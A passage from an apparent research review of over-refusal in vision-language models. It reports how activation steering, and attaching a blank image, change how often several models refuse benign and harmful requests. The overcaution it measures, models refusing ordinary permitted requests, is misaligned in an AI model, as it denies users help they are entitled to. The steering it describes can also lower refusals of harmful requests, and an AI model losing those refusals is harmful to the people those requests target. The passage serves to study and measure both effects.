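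Steering also lowered accuracy in all three models, by 3.0 to 3.8 points on POPE and 1.7 to 2.3 points on ScienceQA. Geng and colleagues acknowledge this drop. Their results suggest that steering can reduce excessive caution in a vision-language model, but don't show that it preserves general ability.

### When a fall in over-refusal is an improvement

Reducing over-refusal is an improvement only if the model still refuses the harmful counterparts of benign requests, including when conditions change. On *MOSSBench*, for example, Gemini Pro Vision refused fewer benign requests than Gemini 1.5 Pro (17.0% vs. 29.3%), but it also refused far fewer of the harmful counterparts (42.7% vs. 75.1%).

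Joad and colleagues report that, for three of their refusal directions, lowering the steering strength from 100 to 10 in Gemma reduced over-refusal from 88–97% to 20–24%. Refusal of harmful requests fell only from 98–100% to 94–95%, but harmful requests closer to the refusal threshold would be more likely to show a loss of caution.

Tests of vision-language models under changed conditions should vary whether an image is present. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) attached the same blank image to 100 borderline-benign text requests, without any steering. Refusals rose from 12% to 63% in Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 12% to 46% in GPT-4o mini, but didn't rise in Gemini 2.5 Flash. The image had almost no effect on neutral requests in any of the three models. It also made models answer fewer harmful requests, so it seems to have made them more cautious about requests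 near the refusal threshold.

The open model Qwen3-VL 8B reacted the same way, and adding an equivalent amount of filler text didn't raise its refusals, so the longer input wasn't the cause. In two other open models, the image had the opposite effect. When a user attaches an image, a steering strength tuned on text could therefore fail to prevent over-refusal in one model and weaken justified refusals in another. Researchers could check for both problems by testing each benign request and its harmful counterpart with no image, a blank image and a relevant photograph, before and after steering.
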